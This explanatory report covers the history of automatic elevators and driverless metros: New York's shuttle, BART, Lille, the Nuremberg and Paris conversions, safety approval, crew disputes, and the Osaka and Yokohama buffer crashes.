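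Automatic elevators threatened the operators' union less than they threatened the operators. Striking elevator operators founded the union's New York branch, Local 32B, in 1934, but it later represented other building workers too. In 1976, when most operators' jobs had gone, it still had 42,801 members and was the largest local in its international union, according to the Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008).

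The security argument had more success with the officials who ran New York's rent controls. A landlord who wanted to replace operators in a rent-controlled building needed the state's consent, which could come with conditions. In a 1953 case published by Leagle, the State Rent Commission had told a landlord it could convert without lowering the rents only if it provided attendants in the lobby or at the door 24 hours a day. The landlord sued, and the first court upheld the condition. In 1957, in *Katz 737 Corp. v. Weaver*, another landlord objected to employing a lobby attendant in addition to the existing attendant or doorman. The judge found the demand reasonable and described the extra attendant's duties as "not merely a luxury service".

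These conditions were a new kind of human-presence requirement, under which the elevator could run by itself but a person had to be in the building for security. Owners could still convert their elevators, even when tenants wanted to keep the operator. In a 1952 case, also published by Leagle, the court let a 15-story apartment house on Riverside Drive convert its two passenger elevators, over a dissent. In a later ruling, tenants complained that they would be less secure without operators, and the state's rent agency approved a doorman with a telephone and a screen showing the inside of the elevators, according to Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Switch to Automatic Elevators*. Visitors had to name their floor, and the doorman would let them up only after checking that the tenant was home.

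That system might well screen visitors better than an operator did. But it depends on the doorman watching the monitor, and he is still several floors away from any attack he sees.

### Laws for the operator's other jobs

New York State also passed laws on apartment building security more generally. One, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Mirrors in connection with self-service elevators*, requires a mirror in every self-service passenger elevator in an apartment building. The mirror is cheap and needs no staff, but it can only warn a rider about someone already in the car, not someone who gets in at a later stop.

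Another law, Public.Law's *N.Y. Multiple Dwelling Law Section 50-C*, lets tenants in a building with eight or more apartments run their own lobby attendant service whenever the owner's attendant is off duty. The attendants can be volunteers or paid staff, including tenants, but they must stay in the entrance hall or lobby and do only security work. Unlike the rent commission's conditions, this law leaves the cost of a human presence to the tenants who want it. The owner does not have to pay the attendants and is not liable for what they do, but an owner who unreasonably interferes with the service faces a fine of up to $50.

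For fires, Hawaii adopted key switches like those in New York City's code. The Hawaii Legislature's *A Bill for an Act Relating to Automatic Elevators* (1974) required one at the street-floor landing in buildings with more than five floors above or below ground. Turning the key canceled the floors that passengers had chosen and sent the car straight to that landing, and the doors could not open on the way. They opened at the landing and stayed open until someone closed them from inside the car. A second switch in the car, worked by the same key, then made the elevator respond only to the buttons inside it, so a firefighter could run it much as an operator would have. The law covered both existing and new elevators, and it required the fire marshal to write the rules for those that owners had ordered before July 1974.

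## How did new metro lines come to open without drivers?

While the owners of New York's office buildings were dismissing their elevator operators, the city's subway managers tried to run a train without a crew. They kept an employee on board in the end, and other automatic metros also had one until the 1980s. The first city lines to run without staff on the trains opened in Kobe in 1981 and Lille in 1983. Both lines were new and had never had drivers.

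### An automatic train with a motorman aboard

In January 1959 Charles Patterson, chairman of the New York City Transit Authority, proposed automating the shuttle between Times Square and Grand Central, a trip of less than half a mile. He expected to save $150,000 a year by doing without 25 train operators and conductors. Two signaling companies paid for most of the work. *Subway Train Is Automatic* (1960), an article in a railway signaling journal, put their spending at $250,000 to $300,000 and the Authority's at $20,000 to $30,000.

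Engineers first tested automatic operation with a three-car train on 2,700 feet of track in Brooklyn. Trackside equipment sent commands to the train as alternating current in the rails, coded at different rates. Code 270 made the train accelerate to 29 miles an hour, and code 180 made it slow to 5. Where the rails carried no code, the train braked and stopped within five feet of its mark. Code 75, sent through a wire loop between the rails, then opened the doors. Removing that code closed them and released the brakes. A clock and a strip of punched film set the departure times.

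Because the absence of a code meant "stop", a broken circuit would also have stopped the train. The equipment made 1,500 satisfactory test runs before the Authority showed it to reporters in October 1960. But the shuttle was an easy case because a single train ran back and forth on its own track. The system did not have to keep two trains apart or set a route through a junction.

Michael Quill, president of the Transport Workers Union, said the union would fight the train. The union's contracts covered 3,100 motormen and about 5,000 conductors. Patterson already planned to keep a conductor or attendant aboard, but Quill still threatened a strike if the train started on schedule in December 1961. The Authority agreed in a new contract to put a motorman on the train throughout the experiment.

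The shuttle began carrying passengers on January 4, 1962, during rush hours only. Automation saved almost nothing because one employee still had to be on board, and Patterson came to doubt that the train could run without any staff. On April 21, 1964, a fire at Grand Central destroyed the train. The fire started under a train on another track, so it is not evidence against automation. An automated train had derailed five days earlier, which may be evidence against automation, though the cause is unclear. The Authority went back to manual trains and did not revive the project, according to *Subway FAQ*, a page on nycsubway.org.

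### What BART's operator could do

London's Victoria line opened in 1968 with automatic trains and one person in the cab, who worked the doors. Its designers separated the safety system from the system that drove the train. One rail carried a continuous safety signal, and a train that lost it stopped. The other rail carried the commands to start, stop and change speed.

When the San Francisco area's BART system opened in September 1972, its trains automatically set their own speed, stopped at stations and opened their doors. One operator rode on each train, whatever its length, to watch the track, monitor the equipment and make announcements.

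Three weeks after the opening, on October 2, a train ran through Fremont station at the end of the line. According to Friedlander (1975), in *Transportation*, it plowed into a sandpile placed there for such overruns. A crystal oscillator on the train had run at the wrong frequency and produced too high a speed command. There were only minor injuries. Hickman (1994), in *A Comparable Systems Analysis of San Francisco's BART*, found that a hazard analysis had identified the possibility of excessive speed commands in 1971, but the design contractor had not investigated it further. After the accident, BART added a second speed-control circuit.

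The train had an operator, who could apply the emergency brakes. But the operator's console originally displayed only the train's actual speed, not the speed the automatic system was ordering, so the operator could not directly see a wrong command. It is unclear whether a better display would have prevented the overrun. Critics argued that BART's designers had left operators no effective way to intervene except an emergency stop. When operators drove by hand, BART kept them below 25 miles an hour, though the railway was built for 80.

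The Office of Technology Assessment largely agreed in 1976 that BART had made poor use of its operators. It found that monotony and light responsibility made it hard for them to stay alert, and did not think inventing tasks for them would help. It wanted designers to plan the operator's job from the start rather than assemble it from whatever they could not automate.

But the Office did not recommend removing the operator. No metro was running without one, and the Office reported a widely held industry view that such a system was "not a viable proposition", because somebody had to take charge in an emergency, evacuate the train and lead passengers to safety.

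The best evidence for this view came from AIRTRANS, a system of small unstaffed vehicles at Dallas–Fort Worth airport. Passengers became anxious when a vehicle stopped between stations, even when nothing was wrong. Some got out and walked along the track, which shut down the system until staff could get them back on board or lead them to a station. The airport also had to hire more station employees to give passengers information.

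AIRTRANS was one of about nine systems in the United States that already ran without staff on board, so automatic driving was no longer the obstacle. The Office was unsure how far their record applied to metros, because their vehicles were smaller and generally slower, and their junctions were simpler.

### Kobe and Lille

Kobe's Port Liner opened in February 1981 between the city center and Port Island, an artificial island in the harbor. Its small rubber-tired trains ran on an elevated guideway, and the stations had doors along the platform edge. It was ordinary public transport in a large city, though it looked more like an airport system than a subway.

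Lille built something closer to a conventional metro. The line was to connect the city with Villeneuve-d'Ascq, a new town with poor transport links, and its system became known as VAL. A history of the project published by Ville de Villeneuve-d'Ascq (2020) calls the local science university the cradle of VAL and gives a prominent role to Robert Gabillard, a professor there. It also has a chapter on the opposition.

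The national government nearly stopped the project. A 1976 decree declared the line to be in the public interest, according to *Line 1 (Lille Metro)*, but the Secretary of State for Transport then refused to approve the construction concession. Lille's metropolitan authority took charge of the work and released the money, and construction began in 1977. The company Matra built the depot, which also housed the control center, and the first trains ran on a finished section in September 1979.

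The line opened in April 1983, which left more than three years to work on the trains and controls after they first ran on the real track. BART's testing before it opened was short, partly because of political pressure, according to Hickman. The Lille line now carries 180,000 passengers a day, according to Railway Gazette. *The VAL of Torino, First Italian Driverless Automatic Metro* (2005) notes that Toulouse, Rennes and Turin later chose VAL too.

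### Why a new line was easier

Lille's metro line was new, so nobody had a job driving its trains and there was no crew agreement to renegotiate before it opened. In New York, by contrast, a union already represented the crews and could threaten to stop the whole city's transit. Unions could still oppose a new driverless line for fear that driverless trains would spread elsewhere, but they had no existing contract clause to defend on that line.

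Designers of a new line could also choose the trains, platforms and controls together. Platform doors work only if every train stops in the right place and has doors spaced to match. Lille's planners could ensure this because only one type of train would use the line. According to Railway Technology, they built the first line's platforms only 26 meters long, a length that suited short trains running often. With no drivers to pay, they had less reason to run long trains, which spread the cost of each driver over more passengers.

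Both lines were closed systems, with no road crossings and no other trains on their tracks. A driver who shares a route with cars or freight trains has to react to whatever they do. A metro in a tunnel or on a viaduct has far fewer unexpected hazards, and its owner can fence off the rest.

A new line also has no passengers to disrupt during testing, so engineers can run trains all day, stop them and start again. On existing lines they have to fit this work around the service, often at night. Lille eventually faced that problem too, when its control system wore out. In 2012 it ordered a replacement system and new trains as part of a program launched in 2010. Railway Gazette reported that the trains had "finally" begun to enter service.

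But new lines were not necessarily safe. BART was new too, and its staff, equipment and procedures were untried. The Office of Technology Assessment found that accident rates in a new transit system's first year could be three or four times those of established systems. It attributed the higher rates more to passengers' inexperience than to automation, because a Chicago line with manually driven trains showed the same pattern.

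### How a GoA4 line does the driver's jobs

On a GoA4 line the driver's work goes to several devices and to people in other places.

Automatic train protection detects each train, keeps it a safe distance from the next, enforces speed limits and prevents conflicting routes at junctions. Older systems detect trains with track circuits, which run a current through a section of rail. A train's wheels and axles connect the two rails and weaken the signal, which marks the section as occupied. On BART, the wheels sometimes connected the rails too poorly for the train to be detected. Many newer lines use communications-based train control, in which trains report their positions by radio and the system sends each one a limit on how far it may go. Drivers used to be a backup because they could see a train ahead, so lines without drivers need detection that is reliable by itself.

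Most new driverless lines have platform screen doors, which keep people off the track at stations. Lille's are transparent and slide open when a train is in place. Some lines use sensors instead. On Lyon's Line D, infrared beams detect a person or object that falls from the platform, and the system stops approaching trains. Sensors don't prevent the fall, though, and a train that is already close may not be able to stop. Between stations, driverless lines rely on walls, fences and, on some trains, obstacle detectors at the front.

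On a driverless line, the train closes its own doors and cannot leave until they are locked. Early figures suggest that passengers adapted to automatic doors. BART's caused 5.5 accidents per million passengers in its first year, and the rate then fell to 4.3 and then 1.6. On Philadelphia's Lindenwold Line, where the operator worked the doors, the rate fell from 2.7 to 1.4 over four years. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that automation did not appear to affect the accident rate. However, the two railways were very different, and BART still had an operator who could stop the doors from closing.

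If a train door will not close, a driver can walk back and look at it. On a line without drivers, controllers see an alarm and can reset some equipment or take it out of use from their desks. If that fails, they send someone to the train. A minor fault can therefore cause a longer delay than it would with a driver aboard, so these lines need duplicate equipment and staff stationed where they can reach a train quickly.

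In 1976 transit agencies considered two-way communication with passengers essential on trains without staff. Cameras on board were technically possible, but most agencies thought them too expensive for the benefit. Under current British guidance, trains without staff should have both. The cameras and two-way communication let a controller judge whether an alarm means a fire, an illness or a mistake, though the controller cannot physically intervene.

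**Evacuating people** is the hardest part of the driver's job to replace. Stopping the train, the usual fail-safe response, protects it from collisions but can leave passengers worse off if it is on fire in a tunnel. In 1979, a fire in BART's tube under San Francisco Bay burned five of a train's seven cars. Controllers therefore generally try to bring a troubled train to the next station, where passengers can walk out. If it cannot move, they cut the power to the track, tell passengers what to do and send staff to meet them. The plan has to allow for passengers who leave without waiting, as they did at Dallas–Fort Worth.

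Roving staff move between trains and stations to answer questions, check tickets, deal with trouble and restart stranded trains. They may reassure passengers at least as well as a driver in a closed cab did. In a telephone survey of 1,586 Chicago bus and rail passengers, cited by the Office of Technology Assessment, people said they would feel safest with a police officer on the train or platform and with help quickly available. Only 8 percent mentioned a conductor or motorman. Between 75 and 80 percent of rapid transit crime happened in and around stations, which is another reason to put staff there.

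### Who decides that a line is safe enough?

BART is an example of how not to approve an automatic railway. California gave its Public Utilities Commission authority over BART's safety in 1957, but the commission had little experience of transit and checked little during the design. The specifications contained few safety standards. BART gave the train control contract to the lowest bidder, whose system nobody had demonstrated. Neither BART nor its design contractor had safety engineers on the project until the early 1970s. In tests before the opening, trains that should have stopped at stations ran through them at 50 miles an hour.

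The commission imposed most of its conditions when passengers were already riding. After the Fremont accident, it ordered more tests and demonstrations before BART could run a full service. BART installed small computers at its stations to check the faulty train detection, and these cleared a train to move only if the pattern of signals made sense. By May 1976 BART had finished and tested this backup, but the commission had not yet approved it. Trains through San Francisco were running every six minutes instead of the planned two.

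In 1973, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, recommended that a state agency authorizing a transit system instead start by defining the safety criteria. The agency would then specify what data the builder must present and how the builder must show that the system meets the criteria. This is close to what engineers now call a safety case. The board also recommended that the agency schedule its own work to keep up with the project.

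The Board also wanted the industry to abandon fail-safe design as its guiding idea, a recommendation repeated in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Methodology in Rail Rapid Transit System Development*. The Board favored starting from an accident, such as a collision, and working back through every combination of faults and conditions that could cause it. On a busy line, one stopped train forces many others to stop or slow down, so a safe response in one place can create risks elsewhere. Some transit engineers replied that the Board had misunderstood the fail-safe principle, and others said they already did this kind of analysis. The Board's point seems stronger for trains without staff, since nobody is aboard to deal with the consequences of a stop.

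France later set out a formal sequence of approvals for metros and trams in a decree of 2003, replaced in 2017. Suppose a city wants to build an unattended line. Taking one hazard, a passenger who falls onto the track, the process would go roughly like this:

1. The city files an outline of the project and its safety aims. It names an accepted system for comparison, perhaps a recent metro with drivers.
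2. It files a preliminary safety case that lists the hazards and the planned protection against each. No driver will see the passenger fall, so the designers propose platform doors.
3. Independent assessors, approved by the state, examine the design and report on it. The prefect, who represents the national government locally, takes advice from a state technical service. Construction cannot start until the prefect accepts the file.
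4. Engineers test the finished equipment. They block a platform door, for instance, and check that the train will not leave. Trains then run the timetable without passengers while staff practice breakdowns and evacuations.
5. The city files the full safety case, with the test results, the operating rules and the assessors' conclusions. Passengers can ride once the prefect approves it.

Independent assessment matters because the builder wants to open the line. At BART, the safety staff initially worked inside the department under pressure to start service. Trial running needs similar protection because it comes last, and shortening it is the easiest way to save time on a late project. The Office of Technology Assessment found that transit agencies often did so.

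### Equivalence and reasonable practicability

French law applies the equivalence principle, known by the abbreviation GAME, to a line's overall level of safety. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead requires an operator to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In a 1949 case about a coal mine, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

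The two tests can produce different results. A metro with drivers might have ten serious injuries a year, eight from falls onto the track and two during evacuations. For a proposed driverless line of the same size, with platform doors but slower evacuations, the designers might expect one injury a year from falls and four from evacuations. The total would drop from ten to five, so the line would pass a comparison of overall safety. A British operator would still have to ask whether more response staff or a better walkway could prevent some of the four evacuation injuries at a reasonable cost.

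Equivalence gives builders a clear target, which is useful when the alternative is an argument over whether any risk is acceptable. But it depends on a suitable comparison, and builders of the first driverless lines had to compare them with metros that had drivers. Reasonable practicability needs no predecessor and requires further improvement as precautions become cheaper, but it leaves more to judgment. The British regulator's guidance on unattended trains combines the two approaches by adding a comparison with railways that have drivers.

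Neither test can establish that a line is perfectly safe. A 1974 study by the US Department of Transportation called it "literally impossible" to make a large, complex control system completely fail-safe. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that defects in train control, manual or automatic, caused about one injury per million passengers and one death per billion. Because deaths are so rare, a few months of trial running cannot show that a new line is as safe as an old one. Approval therefore has to rest mostly on analysis of the design and experience with similar equipment.

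### From two lines to 2,300 kilometers

RATP Dev's *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026) counts more than 2,300 km of GoA4 lines worldwide, including lines that still carry attendants. China has about 1,000 km. South Korea, Singapore and Japan together have 350 km, North America has 120 km, South America 70 km and Australia 55 km. Europe, the Middle East and the rest of Asia share about 780 km, and Africa has none.

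New driverless systems can now open on a scale that Lille's planners could not have attempted. Riyadh built six automated lines with 176 km of track and 85 stations in a single phase, according to Railway Pro's *Study*. The lines carried over 200 million passengers between December 2024 and March 2026.

RATP Dev says that driverless operation is increasingly the standard choice for new metros and that the public has come to expect it. The company runs metros and bids for contracts to run more, and its study relies on interviews with people in the industry, so its count of kilometers deserves more trust than its account of public opinion. One interviewee, Veronica Vanterpool of the engineering firm AECOM, said that people in the United States can feel insecure on trains without staff.

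The study also repeats a February 2024 forecast by Railway Gazette International that the GoA4 network will double by 2030. Doubling today's total by then would mean building or converting about as much in four years as the world has in the 45 years since Kobe, which seems optimistic. RATP Dev expects part of the growth to come from converting existing lines, where drivers already work and passengers need the trains every day.

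## What did it take to remove staff from metro lines already running?

Converting a metro line means removing the drivers from a railway that has always had them, usually while it is still carrying passengers. Nuremberg finished converting its U2 line in January 2010, and Paris finished Line 1 in December 2012. Both cities ran trains with and without drivers on the same track for months, and both found other work for the drivers. London's Docklands Light Railway and the New York subway have kept more staff on their trains. The Docklands railway was designed to have an attendant on board. The main obstacle to removing staff in New York is a labor contract.

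### Why Nuremberg automated a working line

Nuremberg automated its U2 line largely because it wanted to build another line, U3. When the city council planned U3 in the 1990s, it decided to save money by running the new trains through U2's tunnel in the city center, according to KOINNO's *Prüfung und Beschaffung einer vollautomatischen U-Bahn durch die VAG Verkehrs-Aktiengesellschaft Nürnberg*, a case study from Germany's economics ministry. The shared section would need a train at least every two minutes. Trains with drivers had to run at least 200 seconds apart, while automatic trains could run 100 seconds apart, according to the city government, Stadt Nürnberg.

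The age of the trains helped too. VAG, the city-owned transport company, had calculated that refitting its old trains was not worthwhile. Its technical director, Rainer Müller, told Schwarz (2005), in *Aus SMARAGT wird RUBIN*, that since VAG needed new trains anyway, the further step to automatic ones was fairly small.

Buying the system was slow. VAG received only one valid bid, which did not meet the terms, so it canceled the tender and negotiated with the bidder over 20 rounds. Siemens won the contract in late 2001. VAG planned to open U3 in time for the football World Cup in June 2006, but *Germany's automated metro project delayed* (Baker, 2006) reported that Siemens asked in March of that year for another 12 to 15 months of development and testing. The line opened in June 2008, and Railway Technology attributes the delay mainly to the train control system.

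### How U2 changed over

VAG and Siemens started on U2 as soon as U3 was running. The work took 17 months:

1. In August 2008, new trains began running on U2 between 1 and 4 a.m., up to five nights a week. Engineers checked that each train received the right information at every point on the line. They spent most of the time on coupling, uncoupling, stopping and turning back. VAG staff rode along to intervene if necessary.
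2. In January 2009, test trains began to run when passengers could see them, each with two test drivers aboard.
3. In the summer of 2009, VAG carried out its own trial operation.
4. On September 28, 2009, passengers boarded the automatic trains for the first time. Four of the eight trains on the line were automatic and four still had drivers, according to Railway Gazette.
5. On January 2, 2010, the last driven trains gave way to automatic ones.

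The regional government of Middle Franconia, which supervises the technical safety of the city's metro, had to approve the system before step 4. Independent assessors examined it on the government's behalf. Müller (2009), in *U3 success helps automatisation for the second time around*, wrote that some of the assessors would work during the trials but that they would in any case be the last to examine the whole system. They could therefore judge a finished railway and not just a design. The regional government would then decide after a six-week trial run by VAG.

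The hardest technical problem was running driverless and driven trains on the same track. No metro had tried this before mid-2008, when driverless U3 trains and driven U2 trains began alternating on the shared section. Each automatic train received commands through cables laid between the rails. The control system let it move only once the track ahead was clear of other trains, driven or automatic. Three computers made each calculation in parallel. Unless at least two results matched, the train stopped or remained stationary until controllers found the cause.

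Mixed running also ruled out platform doors. Drivers could not reliably line up a U2 train's doors with openings on the platform, and installing platform doors would have disrupted service. VAG instead chose sensors like those on Lyon's Line D, which stop approaching trains if someone falls onto the track.

A late U2 train could also delay the driverless trains behind it. Müller put the usual wait at five to ten minutes and concluded that managing two kinds of operation was much harder than managing one. VAG could not run trains every 100 seconds until all of them were automatic, and it began running them that often only toward the end of 2010.

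### Did the tests find the faults?

Müller reported that between June 15 and December 31, 2008, U3's trains made 67,750 trips and opened and closed their doors about 5.2 million times, with 99 percent availability. Müller wrote that the first few months "could not have been better".

But VAG had service staff on every one of those trains, and when a door failed to close properly, the staff could usually fix it before passengers noticed. The 99 percent figure therefore measures how well the automatic trains ran with an attendant aboard, and is weaker evidence of how they would have run without one.

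Andreas May, who led the project from 2008, spoke more frankly ten years later in a customer magazine, VAG (2018). He said that U3 had not always run smoothly at first and that U2 had a difficult start. The movable step that bridges the gap between train and platform sometimes failed to retract. After U2's conversion, the trackside computers also began to fail without warning two to four times a year, which had not happened when only U3 was automatic. Some faults took two or three years to fix. May did not think a longer trial would have helped, because only regular service with passengers put the full load on the system.

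That seems right for the computer failures, which appeared only after the second line joined the system. They annoyed passengers but endangered no one, because the fail-safe design kept trains from moving. The lesson for other conversions is probably to keep extra staff and spare trains for the first few years, as VAG did, rather than to expect testing to find every problem.

The service later became dependable, with more than 99 percent of trains on both lines running on time in 2012, according to VAG (2013). VAG still needs employees to help passengers on and off and make sure trains depart safely when school groups or crowds from big events fill the platforms, a VAG manager told a conference covered in Deine Bahn's *Technologie nutzen, um handlungsfähig zu bleiben* (2024). VAG also kept drivers on its oldest line, U1. In 2011 it bought trains that have a driver's cab and can run automatically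 on U2 and U3 or with a driver on U1.

### Paris Line 1

Paris attempted the same thing on a much busier line. Line 1 opened in 1900 and crosses the city from east to west. It is about 17 km long and carries up to 725,000 passengers a day, according to Siemens' list of its driverless projects, *Referenzen fahrerlose Metrolinien weltweit*. That ridership is more than three times the weekday total for Nuremberg's U2 and U3 together. Siemens supplied the control system and installed its trackside equipment while the line was in service.

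Paris had begun its conversion before Nuremberg's U2 carried anyone automatically. It could also draw on its own experience, because RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, had operated the new driverless Line 14 since 1998. VAG nevertheless describes the Paris conversion as modeled on Nuremberg's.

The two cities did the work in different orders. RATP installed platform doors along Line 1 while every train still had a driver. This was possible because the trains already drove themselves between stations under the driver's supervision, much as GoA2 trains do, and could stop accurately enough to line up with the doors. New driverless trains then entered service in November 2011 and replaced the driven ones over 13 months.

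| | Nuremberg U2 | Paris Line 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Driven and driverless trains in passenger service together | September 2009 to January 2010 (from mid-2008 on the section shared with U3) | November 2011 to December 2012 |
| Protection at the platform edge | Sensors that stop trains | Platform doors |
| Who approved it | Regional government, advised by independent assessors | State authorities, advised by independent assessors |
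| What happened to the drivers | VAG retrained them as service staff | RATP moved them to other lines or other jobs |

The French approval sequence for new lines also applies to major changes to existing ones, so RATP had to make a safety case for the converted Line 1. It could compare the converted line with both Line 14 and Line 1 as it ran with drivers.

### What the drivers got

Neither company dismissed its drivers to make the conversion financially worthwhile. In Nuremberg, about 85 drivers and workshop employees were already retraining in 2005, three years before the first driverless train carried passengers. Their new jobs would be to help people with wheelchairs and strollers, answer questions, check elevators and escalators, and look for ice in winter. They also learned to drive a stranded train off the line, which Müller expected to be their rarest task.

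This gave VAG a reason to retrain its drivers besides avoiding labor disputes. It needed people near the trains who could fix a door or move a stalled train, and drivers already knew how. VAG still saved money because, according to May, the lines need fewer staff and trains than they would with drivers.

RATP could reassign drivers more easily, since nearly all its other metro lines still needed them. As drivers on those lines retired or left, Line 1's drivers could take their places. Each conversion makes this harder because it leaves fewer driving jobs to move to.

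A union may have good reason to oppose a conversion even if every member keeps a job, because a strike puts less pressure on the employer when trains can run without drivers. When most of the Paris metro stopped during the pension strikes of December 2019, the driverless Lines 1 and 14 kept running. RATP Dev, RATP's subsidiary for contracts elsewhere, lists "independence from driver availability" among the benefits of automation.

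RATP Dev ranks staff relations among the main difficulties of converting existing lines. It advises involving employees early, explaining each step and telling them what their future jobs will be. Nuremberg's early retraining fits that advice.

### What passengers were told

VAG began explaining the project to the public years before opening. Its communications staff sat on the project team from the start to hear people's worries early. On April 30, 2008, VAG received permission to carry passengers, and it started on May 4, according to Railway Gazette's *Driverless operations start in Nürnberg*. On Sundays that month, before the official opening, anyone could ride the new line and back. When things went wrong later, VAG kept talking to the press and, by May's account, withheld nothing.

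It is harder to say how much this work achieved. VAG reports no problems with public acceptance, according to Fraunhofer's *Safe and driverless public transport*. For the Paris region, RATP Dev cites Jean-François Révah, a professor who considers the level of public acceptance remarkable. But both companies run driverless trains and want people to like them, and Révah's view is one expert's impression rather than a survey result. High passenger numbers are also weak evidence, since a commuter who dislikes a driverless train may have no other quick way to work.

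During about a year and a half of mixed running, people traveling within central Nuremberg could let a driverless U3 train go and take the next U2 train, which had a driver. If many had been afraid of driverless trains, some would have waited. Counting passengers on each kind of train, at the same stations and times, would have tested this better than asking people how they felt.

### Madrid and the next conversions

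Paris has since converted a second line, Line 4. Driverless trains began running on it in September 2022 and had replaced all the trains with drivers by early 2024.

Madrid is now converting Line 6, a busy circular line of about 23 km, which the Community of Metros lists among several conversions to GoA4. In 2025 Madrid closed long sections of the line for months at a time instead of trying to do all the work around the service. This made the engineering easier but disrupted passengers' journeys. The plan was to keep drivers on the line until driverless service began in 2027.

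Other German cities have been slower to follow Nuremberg, whose U2 and U3 were still the country's only driverless metro lines ten years after U3 opened. In October 2025, *Urban transport operators of Berlin, Hamburg and Munich join forces* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2025) reported that the transport companies of Germany's three largest cities had agreed to develop driverless systems together. Nuremberg had shown them that a conversion could work, but it had unusually good reasons to attempt one, because it had to fit a new line into an old tunnel and replace trains at the same time.

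### London's attendants

The Docklands Light Railway (DLR) in east London has run automatically since it opened in 1987, with an attendant on every train. It never had regular drivers to remove. Most of its stations opened without staff, so the attendant was the only employee many passengers would meet. Attendants close the doors, check tickets and answer questions, and they can drive the train from a console at the front if the automatic system fails.

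London therefore gave one person several of the jobs that other driverless metros divide among platform doors, roving staff and people on call. Removing that person now would also be a conversion. DLR stations have no platform doors, so the railway would need another way to make sure nobody is caught in a door or on the track when a train leaves. It would also need enough staff elsewhere to reach a stranded train. Nuremberg shows that these technical problems can be solved without platform doors, but the DLR would have to pay to solve them and would lose a visible member of staff on every train.

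Attendants also have some of the bargaining power of drivers, because the DLR's self-driving trains still need staff to close the doors. In November 2015, attendants and other DLR workers went on strike for two days, and the trains stopped.

### New York's conductors

New York's dispute is about whether most subway trains need a conductor as well as a driver. The driver runs the train from the front, while the conductor usually rides in the middle, works the doors and watches the platform.

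Technology explains little of the delay. The L and the 7 lines have modern control systems that can drive the trains, but their trains normally carry both a driver and a conductor. Removing the conductor does not require automatic driving. The driver needs a way to see all the doors, such as cameras and screens, and a way to get help.

The union contract has been a stronger barrier to cutting crews on the New York subway. When the MTA tried one-person operation on the L in 2005, an arbitrator ruled that the agency had broken its agreement with the Transport Workers Union. One-person crews now run some A, G, M and 5 trains and the shuttles, according to Streetsblog.

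Governor Hochul's veto of the 2025 bill left this arrangement in place. The bill would have gone further than the contract by requiring a conductor on every train more than two cars long, according to Reinvent Albany's *Groups Thank Governor Hochul for Vetoing Bill* (2025). My Hometown Today's *Hochul rejects union-backed $10M bill requiring two-person subway crews* noted that this would have added a second worker to trains that already ran with one. Hochul cited the cost, reduced service and less benefit from new trains and signals, and stated in her veto message that one-person operation "is safe".

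The case for conductors is that they do safety work a driver cannot easily do. A New York train can be about 600 feet long, and some platforms are curved and crowded. A conductor in the middle of the train can see a person caught in a door more directly than a driver looking at a screen. In an emergency, one employee can stay at the controls while the other helps a sick passenger or leads people out. If the driver collapses, another employee is on board.

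Opponents answer that other cities manage without a second person, and point to a finding by New York University's Marron Institute that only 6 percent of lines still require one. The lines it counted were in over a dozen countries in Europe, Asia and North America, and included systems larger and busier than New York's. The project behind this research joined four business and civic groups in thanking Hochul for the veto, so it was not neutral about the bill. But its count is easy to check, and so many railways would probably not keep using one-person crews if they were much more dangerous.

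The count is weaker evidence about New York's trains and platforms. Railways with platform doors have largely solved the problem that a New York conductor watches for, and railways with short trains have less of it. It would be more useful to compare door injuries, evacuation times and responses to medical emergencies on New York trains with one and two employees. But the MTA has mostly used one-person crews on shorter trains and at quieter times, so a simple comparison would probably make them look safer than they would be on a full-length train at rush hour.

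Better evidence might persuade a governor or an arbitrator, but the MTA would still need the union's agreement to change the contract. The MTA could offer other work to everyone whose job disappeared, as VAG and RATP did. The subway has plenty of work for people who know it well, and conductors could train as drivers or move to the stations. That would protect today's conductors, but the union would still have fewer members in twenty years.

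## What happened when trains without drivers had accidents?

Supporters of New York's conductors want a second employee on the train in case something goes wrong. Unattended trains have no employees on board, and two of them ran into the end of the track, in Osaka in 1993 and in Yokohama in 2019. Both lines later went back to running trains without staff on board. A collision in Washington in 2009 killed nine people, but the automatic train that caused it had an operator in the cab. Washington's operators then drove trains by hand for years.

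### Osaka, 1993

Osaka's New Tram opened in 1981 and ran with staff on board for its first decade, according to the website Japan Trains Live. It began running without staff in October 1991, when new trains entered service. On October 5, 1993, a train failed to stop at Suminoekoen, the end of the line, and hit the buffer. The crash injured more than 200 passengers, according to The Japan Times (2019).

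Osaka had removed staff from the trains less than two years before the crash, but it had changed the trains at the same time, so the timing is not enough to tell which change, if either, contributed. Someone at the front might well have pulled the emergency brake.

Unattended running resumed after the accident. *無人で自動運転を行う鉄軌道の事故防止に関する検討会（第４回）* (2021), a set of papers from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), lists the New Tram among the country's unattended lines.

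### Yokohama, 2019

Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line opened in 1989 with manual driving, switched to automatic trains with crew aboard in 1992 and dropped the crew in 1994. The company said it had never had an accident before June 1, 2019. At 8:15 that evening, a train at the Shin-Sugita terminus set off in the wrong direction and hit the buffer at 25 km/h. Of the 25 passengers, 17 were hurt, 12 of whom needed more than 30 days of treatment.

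The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway accident with casualty in the premises of Shin-Sugita station* (2021) traced the accident to one broken wire. Two wires told the motors which way to turn. One was live when the train was heading away from Shin-Sugita (outbound), and the other was live when it was heading back (inbound). If both went dead, the motors kept to the last direction they had received. The train therefore ran normally for an hour after the outbound wire broke:

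1. At 7:15 p.m. the train left Shin-Sugita. The outbound wire broke on the way, but the motors kept turning in the outbound direction and the train reached the other end of the line.
2. At 7:43 it started back. The inbound wire was intact, so this trip was normal too.
3. At 8:15 it was due to leave Shin-Sugita again. The outbound wire was dead and the inbound wire was switched off, so the motors kept to the inbound direction and drove the train toward the buffer.

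Several protections should have prevented this or stopped the train. Before departure, the ground equipment ordered the train to switch to outbound and waited for confirmation. The train confirmed the change, but the confirmation came from a different wire, which selected the front cab, so it showed that the order had arrived but not that it had reached the motors.

The train also had a detector for backward movement, which its manufacturer had designed for trains that slip back when starting on a hill. It compared the wheels' rotation with the direction signal, so it did nothing when there was no signal. On New York's automatic shuttle in 1962, by contrast, a missing code made the train stop.

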